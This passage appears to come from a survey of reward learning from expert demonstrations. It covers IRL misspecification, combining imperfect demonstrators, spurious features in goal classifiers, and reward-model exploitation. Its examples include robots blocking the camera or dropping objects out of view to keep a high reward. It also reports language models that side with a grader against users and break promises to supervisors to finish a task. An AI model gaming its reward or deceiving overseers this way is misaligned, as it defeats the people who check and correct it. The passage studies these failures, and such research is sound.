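No model of human error is exact, so it matters how much inaccuracy each one tolerates. Skalse and Abate find that this depends on what the learned reward has to get right. If it only needs to give the right optimal policy in the training environment, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any expert who has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. The expert can therefore be clumsy, but can't let go too early nearly every time. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, both noisy models tolerate only a misjudgement of how noisy the expert is, which just rescales the reward. The model of a perfect expert tolerates no error.

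In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also measured the size of the error. They proved that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies almost in reverse. Their theorem covers any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including both noisy models.

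This can happen when an expert hardly cares about a choice. If one action is worth 0.001 more than another, a Boltzmann-rational expert with a temperature of 1 takes it 50.025% of the time. If it is worth 0.001 less, the expert takes it 49.975% of the time. These preferences are opposite, but the behaviour is so similar that telling them apart would take millions of observed choices. The preference of an expert who picks the red cup 95% of the time is much easier to identify. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't imply that the typical error is large. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which wrong models of the expert led to large errors in the reward and better models reduced them.

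A reward learned from expert examples can be used to find out what people want or to imitate the expert. For imitation, the reward can be useful without matching the expert's intentions. Training an instruction-following agent falls between these two uses. The agent doesn't need a full account of the expert's preferences, but it has to pursue the right goal in rooms where nobody gave a demonstration.

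### Combining experts who are each partly wrong

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the model of the expert's mistakes with a limit on their cost. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a bound εₖ, and a reward r remains a candidate only if

best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ

With a bound of 0.1 on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, the method excludes a reward under which the demonstrator earns 0.7 and the best policy earns 0.9. It keeps the rewards that satisfy the bound for every demonstrator, which Kim and colleagues call the feasible reward set. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it, and the true reward stays in it as long as the bounds are correct.

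Constant rewards also stay in the set of candidate rewards, since every policy is optimal under them. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the candidate under which the demonstrators outperform a known poor policy by the largest margin. They prove that this method can recover a good reward even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators' abilities together cover the task.

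The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The shortfall is how far the truly best policy fell below the optimum under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

A second experiment applied the idea to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each prompt was an arithmetic problem that required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Five demonstrators each used one tool correctly and made a dummy call whenever the problem required another. Kim and colleagues then checked how often the learned reward model scored a fully correct response above one with at most one wrong call. With their method, it did so 70.2% of the time on average,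 and the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. With maximum-entropy IRL, the rate was 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

The low figure makes sense because, with all five demonstrators, four out of five responses to an addition problem contain a dummy call, and a method that rewards frequent behaviour will reward those calls. Comparing the demonstrators with a poor baseline helps because mistakes that both make tend to cancel, so the correct calls stand out.

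The experiment measured how the learned model ranks responses, not how well a policy trained on it would use the tools. The method also needs bounds that developers may not know. A bound set too low can exclude the true reward, while one set too high excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance, which again requires some independent measure of success.

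### Mistaking a correlated feature for the goal

Goal-state examples avoid much of this ambiguity. A classifier like AGILE's gives each state a reward of 0 or 1, which rules out the shaping in the corridor example, and it requires no assumptions about how the expert chose actions. However, if all the positives share a feature that all the negatives lack, the classifier can learn that feature instead of the goal.

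Consider the instruction "put the cup on the tray". In every picture, the tray covers the right-hand end of a table.

| Picture | Label | Cup on tray | Gripper out of view | Cup at right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's finished task | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another finished task | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot holding the cup | Failure | No | No | No |
| Robot beside a dropped cup | Failure | No | No | No |

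All three features fit the labels perfectly, so the classifier could use any of them. If it uses the gripper's absence, the robot will soon learn to pull its arm out of view. Joint training rules this feature out by adding the resulting pictures, which show neither a gripper nor a cup on the tray, as negatives. Using pictures of finished tasks for other instructions, such as "put the cup on the shelf", as negatives would rule it out before the robot starts practising.

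Neither remedy removes the third feature. While the tray stays where it is, a cup is at the right-hand end exactly when it is on the tray, so no attempt by the robot can produce a counterexample. The mistake appears only when someone moves the tray to the left and the robot puts the cup on the bare table at the right.

More examples help rule out coincidences but not this kind of fixed arrangement. An irrelevant feature that appears at random in half of all pictures has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels on five positives and five negatives, so about ten out of 10,000 such features would match perfectly. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, a match would almost never occur by chance. But a million pictures with the tray on the right would not rule out the third feature, because that requires pictures with the tray somewhere else.

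Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe two known cases in which a model learned something other than what was intended. In the first, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. A reward model makes the same error when it relies on the wrong feature. In the second, a game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. The reward was correct, but the policy learned the wrong goal from it. Even a perfect reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue the right goal when the environment changes.

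### How training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor target for training. Suppose it scores 1,000 failed outcomes that all deserve 0, and its errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score will be close to 0, but the highest will be about 0.32, and an agent that searches for high scores will end up near the highest one. Testing the reward model on typical states measures its average error, but reinforcement learning leads the agent to the largest errors in its favour. This results in reward exploitation, in which the agent raises its score without following the instruction.

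Xu and Denil recorded what this looks like with camera images. Besides their work on GAIL, they trained reward models on states labelled with the true reward, then froze them and trained policies on their scores. The labelled states came from an agent at every stage of learning, from random movement to expert skill. Even so, the policies found gaps:

- The walking robot held a pose that looked like walking but did not move.
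- In the lifting task, the robot dropped the object after its gripper had left the camera's view, and still received a high reward.
- In the stacking task, the robot blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

These reward models learned from numerical labels rather than from expert examples alone, so they had more information about failure than most of the frozen models in robotics. They still lacked information about states that no labelled recording contained.

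One common remedy is to train several reward models from different starting points and use the lowest of their scores, so that an agent earns a high reward only when every model gives it a high score. In Xu and Denil's walking task, this worked better than a single model at first, but performance soon deteriorated. None of the models was reliable in the unfamiliar states, so taking the lowest score gave little protection.

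Their own remedy keeps the frozen reward model r(s) and adds a second network D(s), which estimates whether the state resembles those on which the reward model trained:

reward = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

D trains alongside the policy, treating the labelled states as positives and the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture. In the lifting task, it cut off the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. Policies trained this way performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward, and they learned to stack the cubes. But an unfamiliar state may be a good one, so a robot that finds a better way to stack the cubes could lose its reward because its states look different.

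### Freezing the reward model or training it with the policy

The same experiments also show the opposite error. Xu and Denil tried a version of D that treated all of the agent's states as negatives, as a GAIL discriminator does. In the lifting task, the frozen reward model alone gave rewards that were too high, and adding this version of D made them too low. Policies trained with it improved at first and then got worse, because D had learned to recognise the labelled recordings themselves and did not give the agent rewards it deserved.

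A frozen reward model gives the policy a stable target, and developers can test it before training begins, but its mistakes remain throughout training. A reward model trained jointly with the policy can correct its mistakes, but it may also penalise the agent's successes, and the policy's target keeps changing.

A rising reward does not show that the agent is improving, whether the reward model is frozen or jointly trained. With a frozen model, the agent may be exploiting the model's errors. With a jointly trained model, the reward scale changes during training, so a reward of 0.6 today may correspond to quite different behaviour from a reward of 0.6 last week. Both approaches need a separate check of success, even if people watch only a small sample of episodes.

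Whether to freeze the reward model should depend partly on how freely the agent can search. A frozen model is reasonable for a robot that starts from a good policy and practises for under an hour, but long training from scratch needs some other protection. Between these extremes, developers can refit the model during training, as Wiliński and colleagues did, or have people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour.

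### Policies that aim to please the grader

The simulated robot arm that hid the cubes exploited its reward model without any concept of one, by repeating actions that had been rewarded. A language model may have such a concept. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition of a grader is broad enough to include a learned reward model. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

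Reward-seeking is hard to detect because pleasing the grader and doing the task usually lead to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, according to which graders reward double quotation marks in program code while users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

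grader gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate of double quotes in the second

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The grader's taste has to conflict with the users' taste because a model that learned only about the grader's might act as if users shared it.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The change was much smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others.

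Honesty showed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. When its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Much of the late version's honesty therefore depended on what it believed would earn a reward.

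After Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on its tests, its average grader gap on one choice of coding style also rose, from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues caution that the o3 evidence comes from one training run, most of the tasks were short, and models did not always recall the implanted beliefs while working. They also caution that fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

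The study did not test policies trained on rewards fitted to expert examples, and its findings apply to some of these policies more than others. An agent in GridLU cannot represent a grader, but a language model trained with RARO or RAL can. Its reward comes from a discriminator, and it could learn to anticipate that the discriminator favors answers that look like the expert's. Particular tricks are less dependable when the discriminator keeps changing, but producing answers that look like the expert's remains a good strategy throughout. That strategy coincides with doing the task if the discriminator can distinguish sound answers from plausible ones; otherwise, a reward-seeking policy gains no reward by choosing the sound answer.

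Improving the reward model would narrow that difference but would not show which aim the policy had learned. A policy that aims to put the cup on the tray and one that aims to get the grader's approval earn the same reward under a perfect grader, so the reward does not favour either. Observers cannot determine the trained agent's goal from its behaviour, just as they cannot determine the expert's.
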